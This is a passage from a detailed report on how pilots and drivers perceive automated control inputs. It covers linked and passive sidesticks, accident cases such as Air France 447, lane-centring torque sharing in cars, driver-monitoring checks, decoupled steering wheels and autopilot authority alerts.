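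All 12 pilots called the moving stick at least useful for perceiving the other pilot's inputs, and 11 said the same about anticipating the aircraft's behaviour. One said that without it he couldn't tell whether turbulence or the other pilot was moving the aircraft. But the movement didn't make them take over sooner. In the 40 pairs of bad landings that the researchers could compare, pilots took over earlier with the moving stick 21 times and later 19 times, which is close to what chance would produce.

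Uehara and Niedermeier think the pilots waited, as they had been trained to, for an instrument reading such as the pitch angle to pass its limit. Several participants said they trusted the displays more than the feel of the stick. They also knew that some landings would go wrong, so they were already watching closely.

Wolfert's experiment gave a very different result. Twenty airline pilots each sat in an A320 simulator beside a pilot who deliberately mishandled some flights. On two landings this pilot failed to raise the nose, and on two takeoffs he pulled the stick fully back and held it there, which would make the tail hit the runway. Each participant faced both errors with ordinary passive sticks and again with motorised sticks that moved together.

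| | Passive sticks | Linked sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Landing: spoke up | 3 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Landing: took over | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Landing: touched down harder than the 2.6 g limit | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Takeoff: tail struck the runway | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

By Wolfert's count, pilots prevented 80 per cent of the hard landings with linked sticks and 10 per cent with passive ones. (The thesis's abstract gives 90 per cent for the linked sticks, but the results chapter counts 16 pilots out of 20.)

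Part of this gap comes from the way pilots took over. With passive sticks, they had to press the button to cancel the other pilot's input, and five of the nine who intervened on landing forgot. The linked sticks had no button, so pilots only had to move them. The experiment therefore changed both whether the sticks moved together and how pilots took control. The difference in how many pilots spoke up is better evidence for the effect of stick movement, because speaking up didn't require a button in either case.

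The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. Uehara and Niedermeier's pilots usually took over with either stick, so only their timing could improve. With a passive stick, 11 of the 20 pilots in Wolfert's experiment never took over from the missed landing. Movement seems to have helped pilots who would otherwise have missed the error, without making alert pilots quicker.

In the missed landing, the cue was that the stick stayed still when it should have come back. The pilots knew almost to the second when to expect that movement, as did the pilots in the Dutch thrust-lever experiment. Crews can't predict the timing of an autopilot's slow correction for ice in the same way, so success at catching a pilot's sudden error is weak evidence of how many crews would notice the autopilot's input.

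The takeoff results also depend on the simulator, which didn't move. The pilots couldn't feel the nose rising too fast, as they probably would in an aircraft. Wolfert suggests that most of the pilots with passive sticks never noticed the tail strike.

### What the accident counts can separate

Wolfert also looked for the effect in accident reports from 2009 to 2018. After excluding events caused by weather or mechanical failure, Wolfert counted 40 hard landings and 129 tail strikes by jets. Aircraft with passive sidesticks made about 31 per cent of the flights but had 19 of the hard landings and 54 of the tail strikes.

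With about 300 million flights in total, this works out as

19 / 93 million ≈ 0.20 hard landings per million flights with passive sidesticks

21 / 207 million ≈ 0.10 per million with linked controls

The rate of hard landings is twice as high with passive sidesticks, and the rate of tail strikes is about 1.6 times as high. Both differences are statistically significant, but with only 40 hard landings, the true ratio for hard landings could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.7.

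A harder problem in interpreting the ratio is that nearly all the sidestick aircraft were Airbuses, which differ from other jets in much more than their sticks. For example, an A320's computers change the rule for pitch control close to the ground and trim the nose slightly down so that the pilot has to pull back to land. Wolfert acknowledges that this change could make landings harder. A count of accidents can't separate its effect from that of the missing link, because the same aircraft have both.

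The pilots in the sidestick hard landings also had less experience on the type, averaging 939 hours compared with 2,660 in the other group. Five of the 19 sidestick landings happened during training, compared with one in the other group. The number of passive-sidestick aircraft more than doubled in the decade, so fast-growing airlines with many new pilots may have flown a large share of them. The main comparison corrects only for the number of flights, not for the operator or the aircraft's age. Comparing Airbus and Boeing fleets within the same airlines would remove some of the difference between operators, but it would not separate the effect of the stick from the effects of other differences between the aircraft.

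The reports came only from the 72 national authorities that published them online, but the flights were counted worldwide. If airlines in the missing countries fly a different mix of aircraft, the ratio is wrong by an unknown amount. Wolfert checked whether tail length or ground clearance explained the tail strikes and found no significant relation, but with only about ten aircraft types, the check could easily have missed a real effect.

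The individual reports are more informative about the stick. In five of the 19 hard landings, the investigators or the monitoring pilot said that being unable to perceive the other pilot's inputs had contributed. Even if linked sticks had prevented all five, the remaining 14 would still give a rate about one and a half times that of the other aircraft, so the stick is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

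### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and he kept pulling back for most of the descent. All 228 people on board died.

The sidesticks gave the other pilot almost no help in noticing this. The French investigators, whose findings Wolfert summarises, said that pilots have difficulty monitoring each other's sticks and that the aircraft's attitude is also hard to monitor at night or in cloud. They doubted that the monitoring pilot could have worked out his colleague's intended flight path. The causes they listed for the accident included the pilot's inappropriate inputs, the other pilot's late recognition of the deviation and the crew's failure to recognise the stall, but not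 the unlinked sticks. Qi and colleagues go further and write that the lack of a link contributed to the loss of control.

A back-driven stick would not have conveyed the pilot's pull to his colleague, because it follows the autopilot, which had disconnected before he began to pull. Only a link between the two sticks could have done so. Uehara and Niedermeier tested such a link in an earlier simulator study based on this accident and found that it improved the monitoring pilot's awareness. However, only four people took part, and they followed the other pilot's movements by holding the stick.

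The pair of trim wheels between the A330's pilots did move, because the automatic trim was still working. When a pilot holds the stick back, the automatic trim tilts the stabiliser to support the nose-up command. Over about a minute, around the start of the stall, the stabiliser went from 3 degrees nose-up to 13 and then stayed there. The wheels turned with it, giving both pilots a visible sign of the pull, which the sticks did not.

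On the cockpit voice recording, neither pilot mentions the trim wheels. Automatic trim moves them during every flight, and a pilot dealing with alarms and unreliable speeds had little reason to look down at them. A pilot who did notice would still have had to work out that the automation was moving the wheels because someone was pulling on a stick. Blaming a faulty trim system would have drawn attention away from the remedy, which was to stop pulling and push the nose down.

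### Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501

On 28 December 2014, an A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the Java Sea with 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint had caused repeated warnings from the system that limits rudder travel. KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, found signs that someone then reset circuit breakers in flight, which cut power to two computers. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, the rudder moved 2 degrees, and the aircraft rolled left. Nobody moved a stick for nine seconds, and the bank reached 54 degrees.

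A moving stick would probably have done little to prevent that delay. The aircraft had been flying level with little to correct, so a back-driven stick would also have been near the centre when the autopilot disconnected, before the roll began.

The first officer then pulled back through most of the climb and the stall that followed, while the captain gave him the contradictory order to "pull down". The captain also moved his own stick at times, and the computers added the two inputs. A linked stick would have let the captain feel the first officer's pull directly. KNKT attributed the loss of control to the crew's actions after the aircraft lost its normal protections, and did not name the stick's design as a contributing factor. It asked the airline to emphasise standard callouts and the procedure for taking over control.

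Australian investigators were more direct in their 1993 report on an earlier incident at Sydney. An A320 captain abandoned a landing because another aircraft might not stop before the point where their runways crossed. For 12 seconds he pulled back on his stick while the first officer, without being consciously aware of it, moved his own between neutral and nose-down. The investigators said that if one pilot had been able to feel the other's inputs, the crew would almost certainly have noticed the conflict and corrected it at once.

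### How motors put the movement back

An active stick measures its own position and the pilot's force, calculates how hard it should push back, and drives a motor to produce that force. Shifting the point where the stick comes to rest makes it follow the autopilot. Linking it to a second stick requires another term. In a simple version, the force that the first pilot's hand must apply is

*F* = *k* · *x₁* + *c* · (*x₁* − *x₂*)

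where *x₁* and *x₂* are the positions of the two sticks, *k* is the ordinary stiffness and *c* is the strength of an imaginary spring joining them. Suppose *k* is 2 newtons per degree, *c* is 18, and the second pilot holds a stick 5 degrees back. If nobody is holding the first stick, it settles at 4.5 degrees. If the first pilot holds it at the centre, it pulls on the hand with 90 newtons, about the weight of nine litres of water. The second pilot feels an extra 90 newtons as well, so both know that they disagree.

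The software has to do this quickly. The industry guidance that Qi and colleagues describe gives the motor less than 75 milliseconds to build up a commanded force and less than 150 to settle. With a longer delay, a pilot can end up chasing a moving stick. Uehara and Niedermeier used recorded landings because their simulator had only one active stick, and it lagged too far behind the passive one to link them.

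Hegg, Smith and colleagues (1995), engineers at Honeywell, recommended a stick that would move with both the autopilot and the other pilot's stick, reproducing the cues of traditional columns. The sticks in Gulfstream's G500 and G600 do both. Before choosing the stick, Gulfstream compared it with a traditional yoke in a simulator, using ten pilots who had never flown with a sidestick. They performed about equally well in turns with either control, and recovered from upsets six seconds sooner on average with the stick. The comparison doesn't show what the motors added, because the pilots didn't also fly a passive stick.

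### Making a limit something the pilot can feel

Researchers at Delft have used active sticks to restore the third missing cue. In their designs, the pilot feels a single tick when the aircraft leaves its safe range. If the pilot keeps steering towards the limit, the stick becomes stiffer. It shakes at low speed, and at very low or excessive speed its resting position shifts to guide the pilot back.

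Qi and colleagues report that the ticks were effective in alerting pilots and that the growing stiffness showed how close the limit was. However, pilots did markedly worse when the researchers removed the cues, which suggests that they had come to depend on them. Another Delft design gave no improvement the first time pilots encountered it. That is a serious weakness in a warning that an airline pilot might meet only once in a career, unless the pilot has already encountered it in training. Wolfert notes that one participant in a 2021 Delft experiment stalled and crashed while using the force feedback, although the published account doesn't say whether the feedback contributed.

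These forces indicate the aircraft's limits, not what the autopilot is doing. A designer who puts both kinds of cue on one stick has to make them easy to tell apart, because a hand resting on the stick could feel much the same thing when the autopilot moves it left to turn and when it pushes left because the aircraft is near a limit.

### Weight, failures and false forces

Airbus had practical reasons for not mechanically linking the A320's sticks. A link could have let one failure affect both sticks, so the aircraft would also have needed a way to separate them. It would also have added friction, slack and inertia. Motors can couple the sticks without connecting rods, but they add weight, cost and a system that needs its own backups.

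Force feedback also needs accurate data. Qi and colleagues warn that forces based on bad or incomplete sensor readings could suggest that the aircraft still has protections it has lost. On Air France 447, a stick that stiffened according to airspeed would have used readings that ice had corrupted. The false stall warning that shook the Lion Air captains' columns was an error of the same kind. Back-drive is less exposed to this problem because it only shows what the autopilot is commanding, and it does so accurately even when a false reading has made the command wrong.

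Active sticks are now established, but mostly outside airliners. They fly on the F-35 fighter, several military helicopters and the Embraer KC-390 transport, as well as the two Gulfstreams. Wolfert also lists the Irkut MC-21, a Russian airliner whose chief test pilot said the sticks make each pilot's inputs evident to the other. Qi and colleagues say active sticks have spread slowly in civil aviation because they are expensive and hard to certify, and because airliner designers are cautious. Regulators still have no comprehensive rules for them.

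The industry guidance recommends that an active stick fall back on springs if its motors fail or lose power. The pilot can then still fly, but the stick no longer follows the autopilot or the other pilot. A crew used to a moving stick would need a clear warning of this, because they could read a centred stick as "no input" while the autopilot or the other pilot was making a large one.

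## Steering wheels in cars that steer themselves

Unlike an A320's sidestick, the steering wheel in an ordinary car has to move when the automation steers.

Partial automation combines lane centring with a system that controls the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. It can't handle many common situations, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The wheel can help because it starts to turn shortly before the car changes direction.

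### Three torques on one wheel

When the driver keeps hold of the wheel, lane centring is a form of haptic shared control, in which a person and the automation both apply force to one control and feel each other through it. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model such a wheel with three sources of torque, or twisting force. These are the driver's hands, the automation's motor, and the road, which acts through the steering linkage. Leaving out friction,

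driver torque + system torque + road torque = wheel inertia × acceleration

In a steady bend the wheel stays at one angle, so its acceleration is zero and the torques from the tyres, the driver and the system cancel. If the tyres' straightening torque in a right-hand bend is 3 newton metres to the left, the driver and the system must together supply 3 newton metres to the right.

| Driver's torque | System's torque | What is happening |
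|---|---|---|
| 3 right | 0 | The driver is steering alone |
| 1 right | 2 right | Both are steering into the bend |
| 0 | 3 right | The system is steering alone |
| 1 left | 4 right | The driver is resisting the system |

The steering wheel is at the same angle in all four cases, so a passenger couldn't tell them apart. The driver can also feel how hard they are pushing, but they are pushing against the sum of the other two torques. If the wheel needs no effort in a bend, the system may be supplying all 3 newton metres, or the road may be so slippery that the tyres hardly push back.

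In November 2021, a 17-year-old in California moved her Kia one lane to the left on an undivided highway. The car then veered further left, crossed the centre lines and hit an oncoming Subaru. She blamed the lane-keeping system, which she said was on. Her own steering could have turned the wheel the same way, so we can't tell from the wheel's movement whether she was right.

Recording both torques might settle such a case. In a report on two fatal crashes of Fords using partial automation, NTSB (2026) criticised the lack of federal requirements for recording this kind of data.

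Even measuring the torques doesn't always reveal what the driver is doing. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, multiply the driver's torque and the system's torque each by the car's sideways speed, then average each result over a short period. A positive average means that the driver or the system is pushing the way the car is moving. If the driver's average is positive and the system's is negative, the driver is steering against the system and overpowering it. If the signs are reversed, the system is leading, but the driver may be either following or resisting.

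The torque reading is ambiguous because the driver's arms have inertia and damping. When the system turns the wheel quickly, relaxed arms might drag on it with, say, 0.5 newton metres. The reading would be the same if the driver deliberately pushed back with 0.5 newton metres while the wheel was barely moving. To tell the two apart, the software would need to know the torque from the driver's muscles, which is difficult to measure.

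### How a car checks for hands

Some cars measure the torque on the steering wheel to check whether the driver is holding it. Izadi and Ghasemi model the torque sensor as a stiff spring that connects the wheel to the shaft and twists when the two pull against each other. When the wheel isn't accelerating, the reading equals the driver's torque.

The sensor therefore detects torque on the wheel rather than the presence of hands. A driver whose hands rest evenly on both sides of the wheel gives the same reading as no driver. A hand that hangs on one side of the rim with a force of 5 newtons, 18 centimetres from the centre, produces 0.9 newton metres, as does a weight that pulls with the same force in the same place.

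Tesla's Autopilot once relied on this measurement alone to judge whether drivers were paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, followed 14 people who drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. The institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the car displayed a grey icon and a flashing blue light if it did not detect hands on the wheel for a short time. A driver can satisfy a check like this by tugging at the wheel while looking elsewhere.

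Drivers also take their hands off the wheel more often as they get used to the automation. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, ten people studied in Volvo S90s were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. With their hands off, they could still see the wheel turn but couldn't feel it. In the Delft icing flights, six of the eight pilots who missed the column's drift had their hands off it.

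Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise allow hands-free driving under certain conditions, so they need another way to check on the driver. Ford's system monitors the driver's gaze. The NTSB found that even a brief glance at the road reset the timer for its distraction alert. Before the fatal crash in San Antonio, the driver had repeatedly looked away from the road, with only minimal glances back.

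Torque on the steering wheel and gaze are both indirect measures of attention, and a driver can apply torque or look at the road without following what the car is doing. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* calls for systems that check the driver's head or eyes as well as the hands. None of the systems the institute rated did well in every category.

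### Sharing the steering or switching it off

In some cars, a small push on the steering wheel satisfies the check that the driver's hands are on it, and a larger push switches off lane centring. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how systems from four carmakers responded when a driver gently moved the car from one side of its lane to the other.

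| System | Hands on the wheel | When the driver steers within the lane | How lane centring resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Not always required | Stays on | No need |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Required | Stays on | No need |
| GM Super Cruise | Not always required | Stops | By itself, after the driver returns to the centre of the lane and stops steering |
| Tesla Autopilot | Required | Stops | The driver must reactivate it |

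(Nissan also had a hands-free version, which the institute did not include. Software updates may have changed any of these systems since.)

After the driver stops steering, the GM system can take a moment to resume. During that time, neither is steering.

IIHS prefers the Ford and Nissan approach, which it calls cooperative steering. In its rating criteria, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), IIHS warns that a system that switches off whenever the driver adjusts the wheel may discourage drivers from staying physically involved.

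*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,260 owners, provides some evidence for this. The researchers showed the owners a video in which their car was about to pass a pickup towing a trailer, both with tyres touching the lane line. Owners with cooperative systems were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say they would stay hands-free, and 48 per cent less likely when the pickup had been weaving.

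The difference between hands-free and hands-on systems is unlikely to fully explain the result, since each group included one system of each type. But people had chosen their own cars, and the survey recorded what they said they would do. Mueller suggests that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards.

Most owners of each of the four makes believed that their lane centring stayed on when they steered within the lane, but in the Tesla and GM cars it did not.

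Suppose one of them nudges the car away from a lorry on a straight road, and the lane centring stops. The steering wheel is near its centre and needs almost no effort, just as it would with the system on. Then the road bends. If the car carries straight on for a distance *s*, and the bend has radius *R*, its distance from the middle of the lane is roughly

*s*² / 2*R*

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it goes straight on where the road bends with a radius of 500 metres, it reaches the lane line after 30 metres, which takes one second at 110 kilometres an hour. The only cue from the wheel is that it doesn't turn, and the crews whose thrust levers stayed at idle missed the same kind of cue.

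*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an investigation of Autopilot by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, from June 2022 to April 2024. NHTSA analysed 956 crashes and sorted 467 of them into three categories. In 111 of those 467, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, the lane-centring function. We can't tell from this count how many of these drivers thought Autosteer was still on. We also can't tell whether cooperative systems have fewer such crashes, because the count covers only one maker's cars.

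The loss of lane centring is harder to notice if the speed control stays on, because the car keeps its speed and its distance from the car ahead. A driver can easily take this as a sign that all the automation is working. If both functions stopped together, the driver would feel the car begin to slow. The crew of the Aeroflot A310 had a similar problem, because their autopilot released the ailerons while its other functions stayed on.

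A system can also give way gradually. The one Nishimura and colleagues designed reduces its torque when the driver steers against it. Once its strength has fallen to 30 per cent of normal, it treats the driver's push as a lane change and starts aiming for the middle of the next lane. In a desktop simulator, this let drivers change lanes smoothly and improved their lane keeping. However, the software infers the driver's intention from force, so it may mistake an equally hard push to avoid something on the road for a lane change.

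### Guidance in the wrong direction

When lane centring is wrong, a driver who is holding the wheel may be able to correct it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, describe two ways this kind of guidance can mislead. It may get the radius of a bend wrong and apply the wrong torque. It may also hold the car in the middle of the lane when an obstacle is there, so that the driver has to push against the guidance to steer around the obstacle. In their simulator, they limited the guidance to 5 newton metres so that the driver could always overpower it.

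A limit on force doesn't give the driver more time, however. In *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers*, Mulder and Abbink (2011) used a fixed-base simulator to test guidance that helped drivers steer around obstacles. In the reported comparison, the car was 1.4 seconds from hitting the obstacle.

| Who was steering | Share of obstacles hit |
|---|---|
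| Driver alone | 21.2% |
| Driver with correct guidance | 15.2% |
| Driver with failed guidance | 64.7% |
| Automation alone, after a failure | 100% |

Correct guidance prevented about 6 collisions in every 100 encounters. When the guidance failed, the automation would have hit every obstacle on its own. Drivers still avoided about a third of them, but hit three times as many as they did without guidance.

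The figures also show how reliable the guidance would have to be. If it fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, the expected share of hits is

15.2 + 49.5 · *p* per cent

This equals the unaided driver's 21.2 per cent when *p* is about 0.12. In this emergency, guidance that failed more than about one time in eight would do more harm than good. The threshold would differ if drivers had more time to react or had come to trust the guidance over months of use.

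Another simulator experiment compared several ways of dividing control between driver and automation, and haptic shared control gave the best results overall. Sharing control reduced the number of obstacles hit when either the driver or the automation was at fault, but occasionally led to a collision when neither was.

The driver's grip affects how much the guidance can do. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, had 18 people make double lane changes while an armband measured their forearm muscle activity. In some runs, the drivers also had to add up numbers they heard every three seconds. With guidance of fixed strength, the distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel's movements. Their muscle activity averaged 6.3 per cent of its maximum, compared with 6.9 per cent without guidance,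 but the difference was not statistically significant.

Loosening their grip did not harm these drivers' steering, because the guidance was correct. They finished the first lane change an average of 0.36 metres from the middle of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres without guidance. With faulty guidance, a loose grip would let the wheel take the car further off course before the driver resisted.

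A driver who feels an unexpected pull also has to work out its cause. Vreugdenhil, in *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, attributes conflicts between drivers and guidance to the limited information a force can carry. A pull has a direction and a strength, but a pull to the left can feel the same whether the system is following a bend, correcting a drift to the right or reacting to a misread lane marking.

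### Guidance that stops without warning

Guidance can also disappear. In one simulator experiment, 32 people each drove a winding single-lane road five times at a fixed 100 kilometres an hour, once without guidance and once with each of four kinds of guidance.

Two kinds pushed continuously towards the middle of the lane, one twice as strongly as the other. The other two did nothing until the simulator predicted that the car would be more than half a metre off centre. One of these stopped pushing as soon as the predicted error fell below half a metre, while the other kept pushing until the car was nearly back in the middle.

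Near the end of each drive, the guidance switched off without a signal, 41 metres before a right-hand bend. The drivers knew this could happen but not when. The researchers compared this bend with an identical one near the start, where the guidance was working. The table shows the average of each driver's greatest distance from the middle of the lane.

| Type of guidance | Guidance working | Guidance switched off |
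|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond half a metre only | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Beyond half a metre, then back to the middle | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Strong continuous | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

Strong continuous guidance gave the best result while it worked and the worst after it stopped. With it, a driver who let go of the wheel would have stayed closer to the middle of the lane than the average unaided driver. Some drivers nearly did let go, while others resisted the motor.

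Drivers who had been resisting continuous guidance tended to swing towards the inside of the bend in the first three seconds after it stopped. This follows from the torque balance. If a driver is pushing right against a motor that is pushing left, and the motor stops, the wheel turns right. The same thing happens when an autopilot disconnects while it is cancelling a disturbance, except that in the car the driver supplies the leftover force.

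The drivers usually realised afterwards that the continuous guidance had stopped, but most couldn't tell when the occasional guidance had, because it had hardly ever been active. With the simpler version, drivers were more than half a metre off centre only 2.8 per cent of the time. A motor's stopping gives the driver a cue if the motor normally pushes all the time, but not if it is normally inactive.

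The after-effects were brief. Even in the bend where the strong guidance failed, drivers on average stayed at least 3.7 seconds from crossing a line, whereas people driving unaided came within about 2.4 seconds of one at some point in the six and a half minutes before the failure. The experiment therefore favours continuous guidance, although the road was smooth and empty, and each person had only about seven minutes to get used to each kind.

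### Turning, still or folded away

Some cars are designed to drive for a time without supervision and then ask the driver to take over. This is called traded control because the person and the automation take turns. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the pitfalls of the two approaches.

A driver who doesn't have to supervise has no immediate need to feel the steering. A still wheel would make it easier to read or work in the driver's seat, and a wheel that folded away would leave more room. *ZF Lifetec to showcase transformable steering wheel at IAA Mobility* (Dalvi, 2025) describes a concept whose rim folds down in about two seconds.

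A steering wheel that stays still while the car drives itself might slow the driver's response when they have to take over. BMW researchers tested this in a moving simulator with 48 of the company's employees. *Highly automated driving with a decoupled steering wheel* (Kerschbaum, Lorenz and Bengler) compared three wheels. The first was an ordinary wheel that turned with the road wheels. The second looked the same but was disconnected from the steering and stayed centred while the car drove itself. The third also stayed centred, but it had a plain round rim with no visible spokes, so drivers couldn't see its angle.

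Participants did a search task on a tablet in front of the steering wheel while the car drove at up to 120 kilometres an hour. Partway through an S-bend around roadworks, a warning sounded and a red icon appeared. The steering wheels that had stayed still then reconnected and turned to match the road wheels within 0.2 seconds. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Turning wheel | Still wheel with spokes | Still wheel without visible spokes |
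|---|---|---|---|
| Time until eyes on the road | 0.48 s | 0.56 s | 0.50 s |
| Time until hands settled on the wheel | 2.27 s | 1.96 s | 1.47 s |
| Largest steering angle | 13.3° | 12.5° | 10.5° |
| Variation in position on the road | 0.21 m | 0.17 m | 0.15 m |

The still wheel with spokes did not differ significantly from the turning wheel on any of these measures. The wheel without visible spokes did better than the turning wheel on the last three, but this doesn't show that stillness helped, because drivers could wrap their thumbs around its rim anywhere, which probably made it quicker to grasp.

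Simulation errors left only 11 to 13 drivers in each group for the measurements of grasping and steering. With so few drivers, the results are consistent with a still, spoked wheel making drivers anywhere from about 0.8 seconds faster to 0.2 seconds slower to take hold of it. This is reasonably good evidence against a long delay on a gentle bend.

These drivers also had their hands close to the wheel. In another simulator study of 60 people, 90 per cent had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within six to seven seconds after a highly distracting drive. A folded wheel that took two seconds to return might be ready in time for most such drivers, but Kerschbaum and colleagues' quicker participants would have been reaching for it while it was still moving into place.

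In a separate test, 32 of the BMW participants sat through two ten-minute automated drives with nothing else to do, one with a turning wheel and one with a still wheel. Afterwards, 15 of them could not recall any difference, even when the researchers described it, mostly because they hadn't looked at the wheel. The steering never moved more than about 6 degrees either way, so the difference was easy to miss. Still, many drivers got no information from the wheel when it turned.

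About three-quarters of those who had noticed the difference preferred the turning wheel. They complained that a still wheel made the system less transparent and failures harder to detect. Boeing gave similar reasons for the 777's moving column, although these drivers, unlike pilots, had no duty to monitor.

A car could still keep its driver informed without using the wheel, for example through vibrations, which can convey information about traffic that the wheel's angle can't. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) gave people vibrating signals about road and traffic events while they played a game in a simulated self-driving car. They answered more questions about the road correctly than people without the signals, and looked up less often.

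### When the steering wheel and the road wheels disagree

A steering wheel that stays still while the car steers itself creates a risk at handover, because its position no longer matches the angle of the road wheels. Suppose the car is taking a bend with a radius of 750 metres while the steering wheel is centred. In the example car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, the steering wheel would have to be turned only about 3 degrees to match the bend, a difference too small for most drivers to notice. But if the road wheels suddenly straightened to match the steering wheel, the car would go straight on. At 120 kilometres an hour, it would be 0.7 metres off course after one second and 3 metres off after two.

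One solution is to turn the steering wheel to match the road wheels, as the BMW simulator did after a warning. On the simulator's gentle bends, the wheel moved 6 degrees or less. The correction took 0.2 seconds, and the drivers' hands took well over a second to settle, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when a driver is already holding the wheel. On a tight bend with a radius of 28 metres, the example car's wheel would have to turn about 86 degrees. Turning that far in 0.2 seconds would require a speed of more than one revolution per second, which could jerk the driver's hands or knock them away.

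When a driver took over without being asked, the BMW design did the opposite and moved the road wheels to match the steering wheel. This keeps the steering wheel where the driver put it, but depends on the driver having chosen that position to suit the bend. If the bend needs 6 degrees and the driver turns a centred steering wheel by 2 degrees, meaning to tighten the turn, the car runs wide.

The driver may also misunderstand who is steering during the handover. Kerschbaum and colleagues saw some participants steer against the automation after the warning in ways the bend didn't justify. Haptic shared control might make the handover less abrupt. In another simulator study, it helped drivers hold a steadier course after taking over, but also led to more conflict over the wheel when they had to swerve sharply.

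In steer-by-wire cars such as those from Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Toyota, a still wheel wouldn't need a device to disconnect the column.

Steer-by-wire also changes what the driver can learn from the torque. In an ordinary car, the road's torque reaches the driver's hands through a mechanical linkage, even if the system adds its own, but in a steer-by-wire car one motor can supply both. *Low Speed Automation, a French Initiative* (Glaser, Cour and colleagues, 2012) describes an early example, a pair of prototypes. When the driver and the automation shared the steering, the driver felt a torque like the one that straightens the tyres, but it was there to bring the car gently back to the automation's planned path. A driver can't tell whether such a pull comes from the tyres or from the automation unless the designer makes the two feel different.

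## Alerts, training and rules that check what the control suggests

When a control's movement has two possible causes that feel the same, designers can add an alert for the dangerous one. Regulators can require that alert, and airlines can train pilots to check what the control's movement suggests against the instruments.

### When the autopilot is near its limit

In 1991 the NTSB began investigating an airliner that had rolled into a steep right bank while cruising at 31,000 feet. The crew noticed failure lights on the navigation system, checked their other instruments and only then saw the bank. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet and came close to the speed of sound before the crew regained control. According to the FAA, a failed autopilot could roll an aircraft so slowly that the crew might not feel it.

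The FAA issued interim guidance in February 2001 and moved it into an advisory circular in 2006, according to its *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation*. The current circular, AC 25.1329-1C, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to meet the US rule on airliner autopilots and autothrottles, and they may propose others.

The circular says that an autopilot can work normally at the limit of its authority for a long time without the crew knowing, and that they can lose control when it disconnects. Under the heading "bark before bite", it advises designers to consider an alert when the autopilot holds a sustained roll or pitch command, or when the aircraft exceeds the autopilot's normal bank or pitch limits. If the autopilot will disconnect itself because the aircraft is badly out of trim, the alert should come early enough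 for the pilots to take over first.

Under the circular, the design should also address masking, the possibility that the autopilot hides a condition or delays the crew's response. In ice, the aircraft should alert the crew once the ice starts to affect the autopilot's performance. The circular doesn't ask crews to switch the autopilot off whenever conditions get difficult, because the autopilot may help them a good deal. The NTSB, by contrast, had wanted turboprop pilots to fly by hand in ice.

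Boeing's version for the 737 is the Roll Command Alerting System. The table combines information from Boeing's MAX manual and *Roll Command Alerting System (RCAS)*, a guide from Flaps 2 Approach, a website for flight-simulator builders.

| Condition | What the pilots see | What they hear |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot using 75% of its roll authority | ROLL/YAW ASYMMETRY in amber | Nothing |
| Autopilot using 100% of its roll authority | ROLL AUTHORITY in amber | "Roll authority, roll authority" |
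| Bank beyond 35° (above 130 feet) | Bank pointer changes to amber | "Bank angle, bank angle" |
| Bank of 45° or more | Red arrow showing which way to roll | "Roll right" or "Roll left", repeated |

The 75 and 100 per cent alerts work when a single autopilot is engaged. The system is standard on the MAX and optional on late-model aircraft of the previous generation, according to Flaps 2 Approach. The MAX manual page describing the alerts is dated October 2021.

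On the hypothetical aircraft from the roll equation, the autopilot could turn the wheel up to 25 degrees. If the wheel crept right at half a degree per second, the first alert would appear at 18.75 degrees, 12.5 seconds before the wheel reached the limit. The pilot wouldn't have to notice the drift or know the limit.

If a spoken "roll authority" alert had sounded on Sriwijaya Air flight 182 when the autopilot apparently reached its limit, the crew would have heard it about 23 seconds before the "bank angle" alarm, while the aircraft was still banked right. They would still have had to discover that the thrust levers had split.

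A 737-700 upset in September 2011 also fits the alert closely. A pilot who meant to unlock the cockpit door operated the rudder trim switch by mistake. The FAA reports that the autopilot held the aircraft with opposite wheel until it reached its authority limit. The aircraft then rolled, pitched down and lost a lot of height.

In the Comair accident, an alert based on bank angle would have come later. An alert at 30 degrees, just past that autopilot's normal limit, would have given the pilots at most eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected, though the NTSB's simulator tests suggest that even this could have been enough.

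These reconstructions are good evidence that the warning would have come in time, but a simulator trial with and without the alert would be needed to show how many crews would have understood it.

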